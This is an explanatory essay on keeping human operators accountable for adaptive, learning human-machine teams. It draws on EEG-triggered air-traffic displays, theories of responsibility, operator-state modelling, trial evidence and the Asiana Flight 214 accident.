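# Keeping People Accountable for Human-Machine Teams That Adapt and Learn

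## What is an adaptive human-machine team, and what does it mean to be accountable for one?

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more automated systems that share a task and depend on each other to complete it. An airline crew and its flight computers form such a team, as do a doctor and a diagnostic program. The operator is the person who directs or supervises the machine and whom others expect to answer for its actions. In some teams, the machine also keeps an estimate of how busy, tired and skilled the operator is, and adapts what it displays or does accordingly. Engineers, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers have asked whether it is still fair to hold the operator accountable for what such a team does, and what would have to be true of the machine for this to be fair.

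In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) tested an adaptive system with twelve student air traffic controllers at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. The students wore electrode caps while they managed simulated traffic. Software converted the electrical activity at the scalp (the electroencephalogram, or EEG) into a workload index, averaged it over 30 seconds and compared it with a threshold set for each student. When the index exceeded the threshold, the radar screen hid non-critical alarms and aircraft that would not enter the student's sector.

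The changes seem to have helped. With the adaptation switched on, students reacted faster and their EEG workload in heavy traffic was lower, though their own workload ratings did not differ reliably. But the study had only twelve students, and the same EEG index both triggered the changes and measured part of the benefit. The classifier behind the index was also only about 75% accurate at distinguishing easy traffic from hard on calibration data, before the 30-second averaging.

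Suppose a working controller has a display like this one, a case that goes beyond the experiment. Traffic is heavy, the index crosses the threshold, and the software hides an alert that an aircraft is drifting from its assigned altitude, because its rules class the alert as non-critical. Two minutes later there is a near miss. When an investigator asks the controller why she did nothing, she truthfully replies that she saw nothing on her screen that required action. She can answer for the instructions she gave by radio, and perhaps for working with the filter on if she had a choice, but it is much less clear whether she can answer for the hidden alert.

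### Adapting and learning

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers to call AI systems "supertools" rather than teammates, because he thinks talk of teammates misleads users about what the machine can do. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* keeps the word "team" because the human and the AI system are interdependent, with roles that must fit together. A soldier relies on a helmet and a map, but neither has such a role. More important for accountability than the choice of word, the report rejects the idea that calling something a teammate gives it equal authority or responsibility, and it notes general agreement that the human should be in charge.

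An adaptive system changes its own display, behaviour or share of the work, whereas in an adaptable system the person makes the change. The Toulouse display was adaptive because an EEG reading triggered the change. If the controller had pressed a "declutter" button instead, the display would have been adaptable, even if the same aircraft disappeared. This difference matters a great deal at an inquiry, because a controller who pressed the button knows that something is missing and chose to remove it.

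To adapt to a person, a machine needs an estimate of that person's state. *Architectural Framework for Exploring Adaptive Human-Machine Teaming Options in Simulated Dynamic Environments* (Madni and Madni, 2018) calls for a model that follows the human's mental load, fatigue and emotional state, so that the team can reorganise itself to keep the load manageable. Such an estimate is an operator model, and the rule that turns it into a change is an adaptation policy. In Toulouse the operator model was a single number and the policy was a threshold.

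A learning system's behaviour changes with data, but a system can adapt constantly without learning anything. The Toulouse software set its weights for each student from two three-minute practice runs, one easy and one hard, and then applied those weights unchanged while the student worked. Other systems learn through updates, when a developer retrains the software and releases a new version, and some go on learning during use. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes a similar division for automated vehicles, between explicit changes that designers and regulators make from a distance and implicit ones that build up in the car and its driver on the road. An update gives somebody an occasion to test the new behaviour and tell the operator about it, but when a system learns during use, designers have to build that occasion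 in.

### What "responsible" can mean

Much of the confusion about who is responsible for a machine comes from using the word "responsible" for several different relations. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four of them, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a job. The controller, for example, must keep the aircraft in her sector apart. Porter and colleagues add that a reasonable role assignment should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of an unreasonable assignment is requiring a driver to take over instantly from an automated car. Requiring the controller to monitor all traffic on a screen that omits some of it seems unreasonable too. In their view, the filter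 can have a task but not a duty, because it cannot choose to act differently.

Causal responsibility concerns what brought about the outcome. Porter and colleagues use a threshold test, under which something counts as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the result. The controller's silence passes this test, but so do the filter, the rule that classed the alert as non-critical, and the drifting aircraft. Because so many things pass, the test is of limited help to an inquiry. For a shared decision, it is more useful to ask how much the person's own choice contributed to the outcome.

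Legal responsibility means being liable to a penalty or to pay compensation. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a party can be vicariously responsible for something it did nothing to cause, as an employer may be for an employee's mistake. Moral responsibility concerns praise and blame. Porter and colleagues divide it into whether an act is really the person's own and whether the person is open to moral sanction for it.

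In institutions, accountability is the duty to explain and justify an action to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The controller must attend the inquiry and give her account even if everyone there already thinks her blameless. But her account explains little. She can truthfully say that the screen was clear, but the reason lies in the filter, about which she may know very little. Gillespie (2022), in *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*, condenses the legal position into one requirement for designers: an inquiry must be able to trace every decision and action of the team to an identifiable person or role-holder in the organisation that uses or supplies the system. Because this includes suppliers, the right person to explain a missing alert may be someone who never sat at the radar screen.

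### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for holding a person morally responsible. The control condition is that the person acted freely enough and could affect what happened. The knowledge condition is that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with the example of John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. To blame John, it seems we must suppose that he was aware of four things: what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might follow, and that he had an alternative. If he thought the button was a light switch, he was not aware of any of these.

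The controller had control in one sense, because her radio worked and a single instruction would have returned the aircraft to its altitude. But she had no sign that the instruction was needed. Whether she is accountable therefore depends mostly on the knowledge condition. Her lack of knowledge also weakens the case that she met the control condition, since the power to prevent something has little value to a person who has no reason to use it.

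Most philosophers hold that ignorance does not excuse people who are to blame for being ignorant, as John would be if he had thrown away the instructions unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. The philosopher Holly Smith calls an act by which a person causes their own later ignorance a "benighting act". A controller who skipped the training session on the filter might have committed one. But if she attended, the act that left her ignorant was someone else's, because a designer wrote the rule that her brain activity triggered.

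In a harder and probably more common version of the case, the controller knew that the display hides low-priority alerts under load, but not that it was hiding this one. Philosophers disagree about how specific a person's foresight must be. Some require a belief that an event of exactly the kind that occurred might result, while others accept a broader belief that someone might come to harm. She has an excuse on the strict view, but on the broad view a single line in a training manual ("the display may hide alerts") could make her responsible for every later omission, which would benefit whoever writes the manual. The broad view seems too quick here, because with only a general warning she doesn't know where to look, and the filter exists to spare her from looking everywhere.

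### Nobody, or the nearest person

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when the operator of a learning machine lacks control or knowledge, responsibility cannot be passed back to the manufacturer either. He starts from the operating manual, which specifies what a device will do. An operator who runs the device as the manual describes takes over both control and responsibility. For example, a candle's owner is responsible if the house burns down while the candle is being used properly, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. This arrangement fails when a machine learns during use, because its behaviour no longer matches anything the maker could have written down.

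One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The maker could not have predicted this, and no one in the building decided it. It was not a defect in the ordinary sense either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors to learn. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them, and he calls this the responsibility gap.

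Matthias's argument does not fully support his conclusion. A maker who cannot predict a particular stranding can still predict that strandings will happen, and Matthias concedes in a footnote that the maker might answer for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a reply to Matthias, argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem. His argument still supports a narrower point about manuals. They were one of the main ways operators learned about a machine, and they go out of date when the machine changes its own behaviour.

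When no one is clearly responsible for a failure, people usually blame someone anyway. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the blame tends to fall on a human operator who had limited control over the failure. Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone" because the operator absorbs blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

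Her account of Air France Flight 447 describes a failure much like the hidden alert. In 2009 ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors, primary control passed to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up into a stall. When the angle between wing and airflow became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right response, but each time a pilot did so, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. All 228 people on board died. French investigators listed the system's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

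Elish argues that this is more than scapegoating, because the structure of the system produces it. Under the certification rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, which leaves only the human to have failed. US regulations also make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and that wording has stayed the same for decades while control moved to the software. Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents and their press coverage, which shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. She also offers a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine of the 1980s, where the blame reached the manufacturer.

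### Meaningful human control

A third idea is prevention, which means designing the system so that someone can always properly answer for it. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had defined it precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave an account of it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They begin by arguing that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because a person whose job is to push a button when a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little.

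They propose two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They illustrate a failure with an image classifier that learned to separate wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on its test pictures but would have labeled any husky in the snow a wolf. An alert filter could have the same flaw. The controller's reason for wanting alerts is to keep aircraft apart, and a rule that sorts alerts by some convenient stand-in for danger will respond to that reason only as long as the stand-in matches the actual danger.

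The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail when programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander will answer for its use, while commanders accept that they will answer for it but overrate the weapon. The same problem can arise between a display engineer and a controller.

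They also give operators a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers a matching duty to make that check possible. Adaptation makes both duties much harder to meet. The screen a controller checks at the start of a quiet shift will differ from the one she has when her workload rises, and if the system learns during use, the version she checked may no longer exist by the afternoon.

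The account leaves much open, including whose reasons the system should track and how reliably. Seven years later, Calvert still finds that the concept lacks explicit enough guidelines for practical use. The National Academies describe a more workable list from a NATO working group. It covers whether the human has freedom of choice, the ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. The controller may well have had the first two, but she did not understand the situation and could not have predicted which alert would go missing.

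### Three places where learning breaks the chain

Gillespie begins with the older kind of team, in which the machines are deterministic and the human does all the adapting. Users form a dependable mental picture of the equipment and accept responsibility for what they tell it to do. Gillespie then identifies three problems that machine learning introduces, before proposing a layered architecture that limits what each part of a system may do without referring to a higher level. The three problems come from an engineer's reasoning about how teams with learning machines would go wrong, not from trials, but each has a recognisable counterpart in the control room.

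One problem is that an interface that adapts to the team leader may hide something the leader needs to see, as happened with the hidden alert. However much it adapts, it must keep showing what Gillespie calls "the essential information", meaning whatever the leader needs in order to take responsibility for the team's actions. Deciding what is essential is hard, because showing everything would defeat the purpose of adapting, and the leader, who is best placed to decide, can't assess information that the interface has hidden.

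Another lies in the planner, the software that allocates tasks and resources. Once allocation is automatic, the team leader no longer chooses which subsystem does which job, and once the planner learns, the allocation changes in ways nobody can fully predict. Suppose a planner passes some of an air traffic controller's aircraft to an automated sequencing tool whenever it estimates that she is busy. It might pass six on Tuesday and nine on Wednesday, in much the same traffic. She would have to find out which aircraft were still hers before she could answer for them.

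The remaining problem arises at lower levels, in subsystems that learn separately. A subsystem may adapt to circumstances at its own level while the levels above keep issuing requests as if nothing had changed. When the response is not what the higher levels expected, both sides try to correct the situation, and Gillespie thinks confusion is highly likely unless there is close feedback between them. In the control room, for example, the conflict detector that feeds the alert filter could adjust itself over some weeks and begin to grade as routine a kind of drift that it used to grade as critical. The filter, unchanged, would then hide alerts about that drift from a busy controller, even one who has read its documentation and knows that it hides routine alerts.

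## How does a system model its operator, and what does it change in response?

An alert filter like the one in the control room acts on an estimate of how hard the controller is working. If the estimate is wrong, the filter hides alerts she had time to read, or leaves her screen cluttered when she is too busy to read them all. How much we can fairly hold her accountable for therefore depends partly on where the estimate comes from and how often it is right.

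### From adaptive aiding to brain signals

The idea of a machine that helps only when needed is older than the sensors. In the 1970s the engineer William Rouse proposed that a computer and its human supervisor should divide decisions differently as the situation changed, and in the 1980s he wrote about this as "adaptive aiding". The idea was attractive partly because people who only watch fixed automation tend to monitor it badly, lose track of the situation and get out of practice.

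This left open what should switch the help on. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, list three kinds of trigger. The machine can respond to an event in the task, such as a surge in traffic, but then its designers must assume that the event will overload whoever is on duty. It can respond to a drop in the operator's performance, though by then the operator is already struggling. Or it can respond to physiological signals, which arrive continuously and don't require the operator to do anything extra.

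Alan Pope and two colleagues built one of the first EEG-driven loops in 1995, using an engagement index. The most common form of the index divides the power of fast beta waves by the combined power of slower alpha and theta waves. Beta activity tends to accompany alertness, while alpha and theta activity tend to increase as vigilance drops. The software computed the index over a 40-second window, updated it every two seconds and changed the mode of automation accordingly. Later laboratory studies used similar indices to switch a tracking task between manual and automatic control. In 2014, a small experiment applied the method to air traffic control. Its four controllers felt they did better with the adaptation on, but Aricò and colleagues note that the difference was not statistically significant. Their own Toulouse study followed in 2016.

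Di Flumeri and colleagues then reversed the Toulouse approach. Fourteen professional Italian controllers supervised simulated air traffic in which software did nearly all the work, so the danger was inattention. When EEG and eye tracking indicated that a controller's vigilance was falling, the system lowered the level of automation and returned some manual tasks, such as accepting incoming aircraft. They report that this kept controllers more involved, as measured by performance, self-report and physiological data.

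### Six layers between the sensor and the screen

*Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* (Vogl, 2026) divides the loop into six layers. Vogl, who works at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, claims no new sensor or algorithm, and nobody has yet tested the architecture as a whole. It is useful because it separates four claims that are easy to confuse: that a reading is sound, that it indicates overload, that the overload will lead to a mistake, and that changing the display would prevent the mistake. Each of the first five layers ends with a check, which Vogl calls a gate. If the evidence doesn't pass, the system has to draw a weaker conclusion or take a more limited action. The sixth layer sets the limits on how the system may act.

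The lowest layer, sensing, takes in signals from the person (brain, heart, eyes), the person's work (control movements, delays in answering the radio) and the machine (which mode the automation is in). It passes on a record of these observations, including any gaps, which matter because later calculations can't recover what no sensor measured. Vogl warns that adding sensors can give a system more data without making the data much easier to interpret.

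Next, the system checks the quality of the signals. Movement, muscle activity, a loose electrode or a change in lighting can distort a reading. The Toulouse students talked and moved as they would at work, so the software subtracted the effect of blinks from the EEG and discarded any two-second stretch in which the voltage went above 100 microvolts or jumped too abruptly. This layer should output the remaining data and a record of how badly they were distorted. It can fail by cleaning a poor signal until it looks like a good one. It can also miss a shared fault, since a single movement can disturb several sensors at once and their agreement then looks like confirmation. Kulkarni and Kuber (2026), in *Detecting and Improving Human Cognitive State in Real-Time Using Data-Driven Adaptive Systems*, reviewed 27 systems that sense a person's state and respond to it, and found none whose developers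 had validated a real-time cleaning method under realistic noise.

The third layer compares the cleaned readings with a baseline of what is usual for this person at this stage of the task. It outputs the deviation from that baseline and some indication of how far to trust it. A fast pulse means little during a demanding landing but more during a quiet cruise. Individual baselines seem worthwhile. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment by Wilson and Russell in which automation tuned to the individual had more potential benefit than automation tuned to group averages. But a personal baseline goes out of date as the operator learns, tires or moves to different work, and the obvious remedy is to keep updating it.

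Vogl warns that this remedy can hide the fatigue the software is meant to detect. If the software keeps updating the baseline with recent readings, it can come to treat fatigue as normal. Suppose a fatigue index rises by one point every ten minutes, and the system raises an alarm when the index is five points above the baseline. The baseline is a running average that trails the index by about half an hour. The index rises three points in that time, so the gap settles at three and never reaches five. After four hours, the index has risen 24 points without an alarm. A baseline fixed at the start of the shift would have triggered an alarm after 50 minutes, but it would also trigger alarms for harmless changes, such as a move to a busier sector. Vogl wants systems to distinguish a justified recalibration from a real change in the person, but this is hard to do.

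State inference, the fourth layer, uses the deviation to judge the person's state, for example whether she is overloaded, tired or distracted. This looks like the least reliable layer. Theta activity tends to increase with both heavy workload and drowsiness, but an overloaded controller needs less to do and a drowsy one probably needs more. Alpha activity helps to distinguish the two because it tends to fall with load and rise with drowsiness, but stress and surprise also produce overlapping signals. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation*, a 2026 review, describes a simulator study of 14 experienced F-16 pilots in which brain, heart and skin measures explained only 2.2% of the variance in how hard the pilots said they were working.

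Other studies report much higher accuracy, but some of these results may be circular. Kulkarni and Kuber observe that many studies define a state by a physiological sign, such as raised theta for high workload, and then test the classifier against the same sign.

Vogl responds by letting a system skip the fourth layer and go straight from the readings to a prediction of a specific event, without any claim about whether the person is tired or stressed, provided that someone has validated this route separately. Vogl calls this the "construct-light" pathway. It also seems better for accountability, because an investigator can compare a set of predictions with what happened afterwards, but has no comparable way to check whether a pilot was "overloaded" at 10:42.

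The fifth layer, the forecast, uses either the inferred state or the readings themselves to estimate the chance of a defined event within a set time, such as a missed radio call in the next 30 seconds. A forecast can arrive too late to be useful, or it can wrongly indicate approaching failure when the operator is only working hard. Designers may also be tempted to treat the lack of a reliable forecast as a sign of low risk. Few systems make forecasts. All 27 in Kulkarni and Kuber's review were reactive, detecting a state only after it had begun.

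The adaptation policy, at the top, takes the forecast and a list of permitted changes and selects one change or none. Vogl treats doing nothing as a legitimate choice because a forecast describes what is likely if conditions continue, and showing that a change would help requires separate evidence. The policy also needs rules for how long a change lasts and when to undo it. Otherwise, the display could switch back and forth every time the estimate crossed the threshold. Once the system has acted, its evidence becomes harder to interpret. A controller's workload index may fall because she has caught up, or only because her screen now shows her less.

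### When most of the alarms are wrong

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm, if what it detects is rare. Suppose that a controller is overloaded 5% of the time. The detector catches 90% of the overloaded periods (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 90% of the normal ones (its specificity). Out of 1,000 periods, 50 are overloaded and the detector flags 45 of them. The other 950 are normal, and it flags 95 of those by mistake. That makes 140 alarms, of which 45 are correct:

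(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 32%

Laboratory tests tend to hide this problem because researchers often train and test on equal amounts of easy and hard work. At a base rate of 50%, 90% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Real detectors are also often less accurate. *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (van Weelden, Prinsen and colleagues, 2025) describes an EEG classifier that was 78% accurate on recordings divided equally between low and high workload. Its reported scores imply a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of about 79%. If it performed equally well in a job where overload occurred 5% of the time, only about 16% of its overload alarms would be correct.

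A designer can reduce false alarms by requiring the detector to flag two periods in a row before it raises an alarm. If its errors in each period were independent, the share of alarms that are correct would rise from 32% to 81%. The detector would also miss 19% of the overloaded spells instead of 10%, and it would react one period later. The real gain would probably be smaller, because errors tend to persist, as when an electrode comes loose and stays loose.

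The harm from a false alarm depends on what it triggers. One of the Toulouse adaptations highlighted the aircraft that was calling on the radio, and a needless highlight does very little harm. Hiding alerts is more serious, because with a detector like the one above, about two-thirds of the filter's activations would withhold information from a controller who was not overloaded. An investigator who learned that the filter was on at the time of a near miss could not conclude that the controller had been overloaded.

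### A hypothetical instrument approach

Vogl illustrates the six layers with an invented case. A pilot in a simulator is flying an instrument approach by hand and is about to capture the localizer, the radio beam that marks the line of the runway. The system must predict whether the aircraft will drift too far sideways during the 30 seconds around capture.

About a minute beforehand, the pilot's head movements contaminate the EEG. The software drops the affected EEG features and continues with the remaining sensors. It is allowed to do this only because its developers have validated that reduced set. The pilot's body shows signs of moderate effort, as expected at this point, but the flight path is normal and the radio replies are prompt. The system cannot distinguish productive engagement from straining to keep up, so it assigns no label. It forecasts a low risk of drift and changes nothing.

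The pilot's gaze then narrows to a small part of the instrument display, the radio replies slow down, and the sideways error begins to grow. The EEG is usable again but still doesn't distinguish fatigue from workload. The system has not updated its baseline in the meantime, so the deterioration remains visible, and the forecast now crosses the risk criterion. In response, the system postpones a routine status reminder on the pilot's electronic flight bag (a tablet for documents and checklists) until after the capture. It does not change the flight-critical alerts or the flight guidance. It releases the reminder once the flight path has steadied.

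Postponing a reminder is a very small intervention for such an elaborate system, which seems to be Vogl's point. It is also easier to account for than the Toulouse kind of filter, because the pilot still gets the reminder, only later. However, Vogl avoids the hardest parts by stipulating that earlier work has validated the forecast, the reduced set of sensors and the benefit of postponing the reminder. Vogl also leaves open whether the system should tell the pilot what it has inferred, since an explanation might add to a busy pilot's workload.

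### Preference, skill and reliance

Workload, fatigue and attention are states that can change within minutes. Some operator models estimate things that last longer, usually from what a person has done or said, which doesn't require electrodes.

A preference model records what someone likes or tends to choose. The most familiar example is probably an AI assistant's memory. ChatGPT and several other assistants can keep notes on a user's job, projects and preferred style of answer from earlier conversations. The software adds relevant notes to the language model's input, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers. Such an assistant learns during use even if nobody retrains the language model.

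Skill is harder to estimate, because good performance may just mean the task was easy. A mistake about skill can also do more damage than a mistake about style. Suppose a user asks an assistant a question for a friend who is a nurse, and the assistant stores a note that the user is a nurse. Months later, it might leave out a basic warning about a medicine because a nurse would not need it. A wrong workload estimate usually corrects itself when the traffic changes, whereas a wrong note can persist until someone finds it. However, a user who can open the note can see at once that it is false, while a controller can't check an EEG index this way.

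A reliance model estimates how far a person follows the machine. Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, describe three layers of trust: a person's general disposition to trust, the effect of the situation, and what the person has learned from experience with the system. The policy also has to account for whether the person or the machine is better at the task, because following a machine that is worse than you is misuse and ignoring one that is better is disuse.

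Abbass and colleagues recount experiments by Dzindolet and others in which people new to an automated aid tended to assume it was good and relied on it too much. After some experience with it, they relied on it too little, even when it outperformed them. Continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own eliminated this under-reliance, so a sensible adaptation in that case would be to show people the comparison. Systems can also estimate trust from physiological signals and behaviour, but Vogl notes that one such model from 2025 had limited success in generalising across participants.

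The type of model affects what the operator can object to. An operator can dispute a recorded preference in ordinary words, but disputing a state estimate requires access to the signals and someone who can interpret them. State models can also end up modeling emotion, which European law restricts at work.

### What the system can change

Most adaptations change one of five things. The system can add, remove or highlight information on the display. It can change when it presents information, as in Vogl's postponed reminder. It can change its advice, for instance by proposing solutions in a particular air traffic controller's style. It can move tasks between the person and the machine, as in Di Flumeri and colleagues' study. Or it can change who has the authority to act, so that the machine may do something that previously needed the operator's consent.

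*A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* (2026) proposes that a system use the least intrusive response that works, given the strength of its evidence about the pilot's state. Weak evidence would justify only monitoring or a request for confirmation. Moderate confidence would justify simplifying non-critical information or deferring a task. Only strong evidence combined with severe consequences would justify recommending a transfer of tasks, or a safety action authorised in advance.

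Preferring the least intrusive change is sensible as a safety rule, but it may be a poor guide to accountability, because the least intrusive changes are often the hardest to notice. A pilot will probably notice if the autopilot takes over and can report it afterwards, but if the system withholds an alert, the pilot has nothing to report. Less intrusive changes therefore need at least as good a record as drastic ones.

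### What the trials have found

*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) shows how easily people can miss such a change. In the experiment, twenty-five military students each commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy, working from several large displays. An eye tracker followed their gaze on the main map display. If something critical changed, such as the loss of a drone, and the commander did not look at it within three seconds, the system displayed a message, changed a colour or flashed a red box. The system's model of the operator consisted almost entirely of a record of where the person had looked.

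Performance improved significantly with the cues, yet 88% of participants did not notice them. Jei and colleagues count this as a success, since the cues were unobtrusive. But most of these commanders could not have told an inquiry that software had been directing their attention. The system also fails to show a cue when people look straight at something without taking it in. Because the control condition had no cues, the trial cannot show whether the eye tracker was necessary. Cues that appeared after every critical change might have worked just as well, or they might have become a nuisance.

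Juárez, Hernández-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial–Temporal EEG Imaging for Dual-Loop Neuro-Adaptive Simulation*, adapted the timing of radio calls. In 25 pairs, a pilot wore an EEG headset while an engineer watched a traffic light that indicated whether to speak on the radio, wait or stay silent. The pilot also received vibration cues. With the full system, mistimed calls fell from 4.1 to 2.7 per session. But the researchers defined a mistimed call as one that the engineer attempted while the light was red, so the result shows mainly that engineers followed the light. It is little evidence of whether red was the right moment for silence.

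Pilots also reacted to critical warnings in 231 milliseconds instead of 487. The vibration cues appear to explain this improvement, since reaction times were almost unchanged, at 482 milliseconds, with the traffic light alone. Near misses in the difficult scenarios fell by 12%, which is perhaps the most useful figure because it does not depend on the colour of the light.

The trial by van Weelden and colleagues was a harder test of the operator model, because difficulty also changed in the comparison condition. Fifteen Dutch air force pilots flew short tasks in a virtual reality simulator, with five levels ranging from clear weather to heavy fog with a false horizon. In one condition, the EEG classifier rated each two-minute flight as low or high workload and made the next flight one level harder or easier. In the other, the levels rose from easiest to hardest. Workload, engagement and flying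 performance did not differ significantly between the conditions, though fifteen pilots are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The pilots preferred the adaptive version, but they said so after the researchers had told them which one it was.

Kulkarni and Kuber's review suggests that this result is not a fluke. The 27 studies had a median of 20 participants, ten had no control condition, and none reached field validation. Only three adjusted the level of automation, the change that matters most in a cockpit or control room. In one study, a yoked control group received the same changes in difficulty as the adaptive group, but at moments unrelated to their own brain activity, and improved about as much. In another, all 24 participants received fake feedback about their brain activity and improved anyway. That study tested a kind of brain training that is especially prone to placebo effects,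 so its result may not apply to tasks like monitoring a radar screen. The yoked result is more worrying for adaptive automation because it may mean that the changes in difficulty help but the operator model contributes little.

The Toulouse study can't settle this either. Its display adapted more often in heavy traffic than in light, so the EEG index was tracking something real, but a simple count of the aircraft in the sector might have done the same. The researchers compared adaptation only with no adaptation. A yoked group, whose screens changed according to another student's workload, would have helped show whether the students benefited from the EEG trigger or just from a less cluttered screen.

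## What happens to the operator's control when the system keeps changing?

Even if the trigger changes the display only when it should, the controller still has to work with a machine that behaves differently at eleven o'clock than it did at ten. To direct it, or to decide that it needs no directing, she must have some idea of what it will do next. Psychologists call this idea a mental model. The National Academies describe a mental model as organising what a person knows about the current situation and how it is developing, so that they can anticipate what comes next.

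When a machine gives advice, part of the operator's mental model is a sense of when that advice is good. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) represent this sense as a simple function that labels each case "trust" or "don't trust". In their example, a doctor uses a program that predicts which discharged patients will soon return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust its predictions for elderly patients.

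Much of this learning happens on the job. *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015) reports a 2012 study in which 60% of the pilots said it took about three months of flying with the autoflight system before they felt comfortable with their understanding of it. The pilots estimated that about 42% of their learning came from line flying rather than the classroom. If a supplier had revised the software every two months, many of them might never have caught up.

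A person's mental model can also go out of date without their noticing. Once the doctor trusts the program on elderly patients, she has less reason to check its predictions for them, so she collects less evidence of whether it has changed. Feedback may also be slow. If the program predicts that a patient will not return within 30 days, she may have to wait a month to find out whether it was right.

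### Asiana Airlines Flight 214

An operator's mental model of a machine can fail even if the machine never learns. Many automated systems have several modes and behave differently in each. Mode confusion occurs when the operator believes the machine is in one mode but it is in another. Automation surprise occurs when the machine does something the operator did not expect. Both happened on 6 July 2013, shortly before a Boeing 777 arriving from Seoul struck a seawall at San Francisco International Airport. Three of the 307 people on board died.

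The official account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). A captain new to the 777 was flying, an instructor captain was monitoring him, and a third pilot was observing. The aircraft was too high, so the trainee tried to descend faster by selecting a mode called "flight level change speed", which takes the aircraft towards the altitude the crew has selected. But less than a minute earlier, as Rosenkrans recounts, he had selected 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that altitude, so it began to climb.

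The trainee reacted quickly, disconnecting the autopilot and pulling the thrust levers back to idle. This also switched the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control airspeed. The cockpit display marked the change for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots noticed.

The trainee believed the autothrottle would go back to controlling the speed after he moved the levers. He also believed it would always wake up if the aircraft became too slow, but the wake-up feature did not work in HOLD. At 500 feet the airspeed was 137 knots, exactly right for the approach, but it was falling and the engines were still at idle. The instructor called out "speed" at 90 feet, when the aircraft was down to 110 knots, according to the board's slides on *Operational Factors*. The instructor added power, but too late to climb away. Investigators estimated that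 the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low airspeed and the trainee at least 24.

The climb surprised the trainee, but he could see that something was wrong and responded. The change to HOLD was more dangerous because at first it made no visible difference to the flight. The engines were at idle, where he wanted them, and a working autothrottle would probably have kept them there until the speed fell to 137 knots. William Bramble, one of the investigators, explained that pilots' expectations guide where they look. These pilots thought the autothrottle was controlling the airspeed, so they paid less attention to the airspeed themselves.

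The crew had physical control almost until the end, because either captain could have pushed the thrust levers forward. The NTSB's statement of cause put the crew's errors first, including the "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control". The contributing factors it listed included the complexity of the automation and its inadequate description in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. The NTSB thought a simpler design and better training would both help.

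A ground instructor at Asiana told investigators that he had warned a class that included the trainee about the HOLD exception. That one remark seems a weak basis for blaming the trainee, since investigators found similar gaps in other Asiana pilots' understanding and the same instructor thought Boeing's manual should have given a more explicit warning. On the broad view of foresight, though, it might be enough to make the trainee responsible. The instructor's warning was still correct on the day of the accident because the 777's logic had stayed the same, but with a learning system it might have been out of date by then.

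### Taking over when automation fails

Asiana's policy was to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. The NTSB thought that with more practice flying the 777 by hand, the trainee would most likely have noticed the falling airspeed and added power. People who hand a task to a machine tend to lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, and then find it harder to take the task back. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. People may also lose the feeling that the machine's actions are their own. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* notes that some researchers regard this loss as one cause of the out-of-the-loop problem, and that the feeling is linked to how responsible people feel for outcomes.

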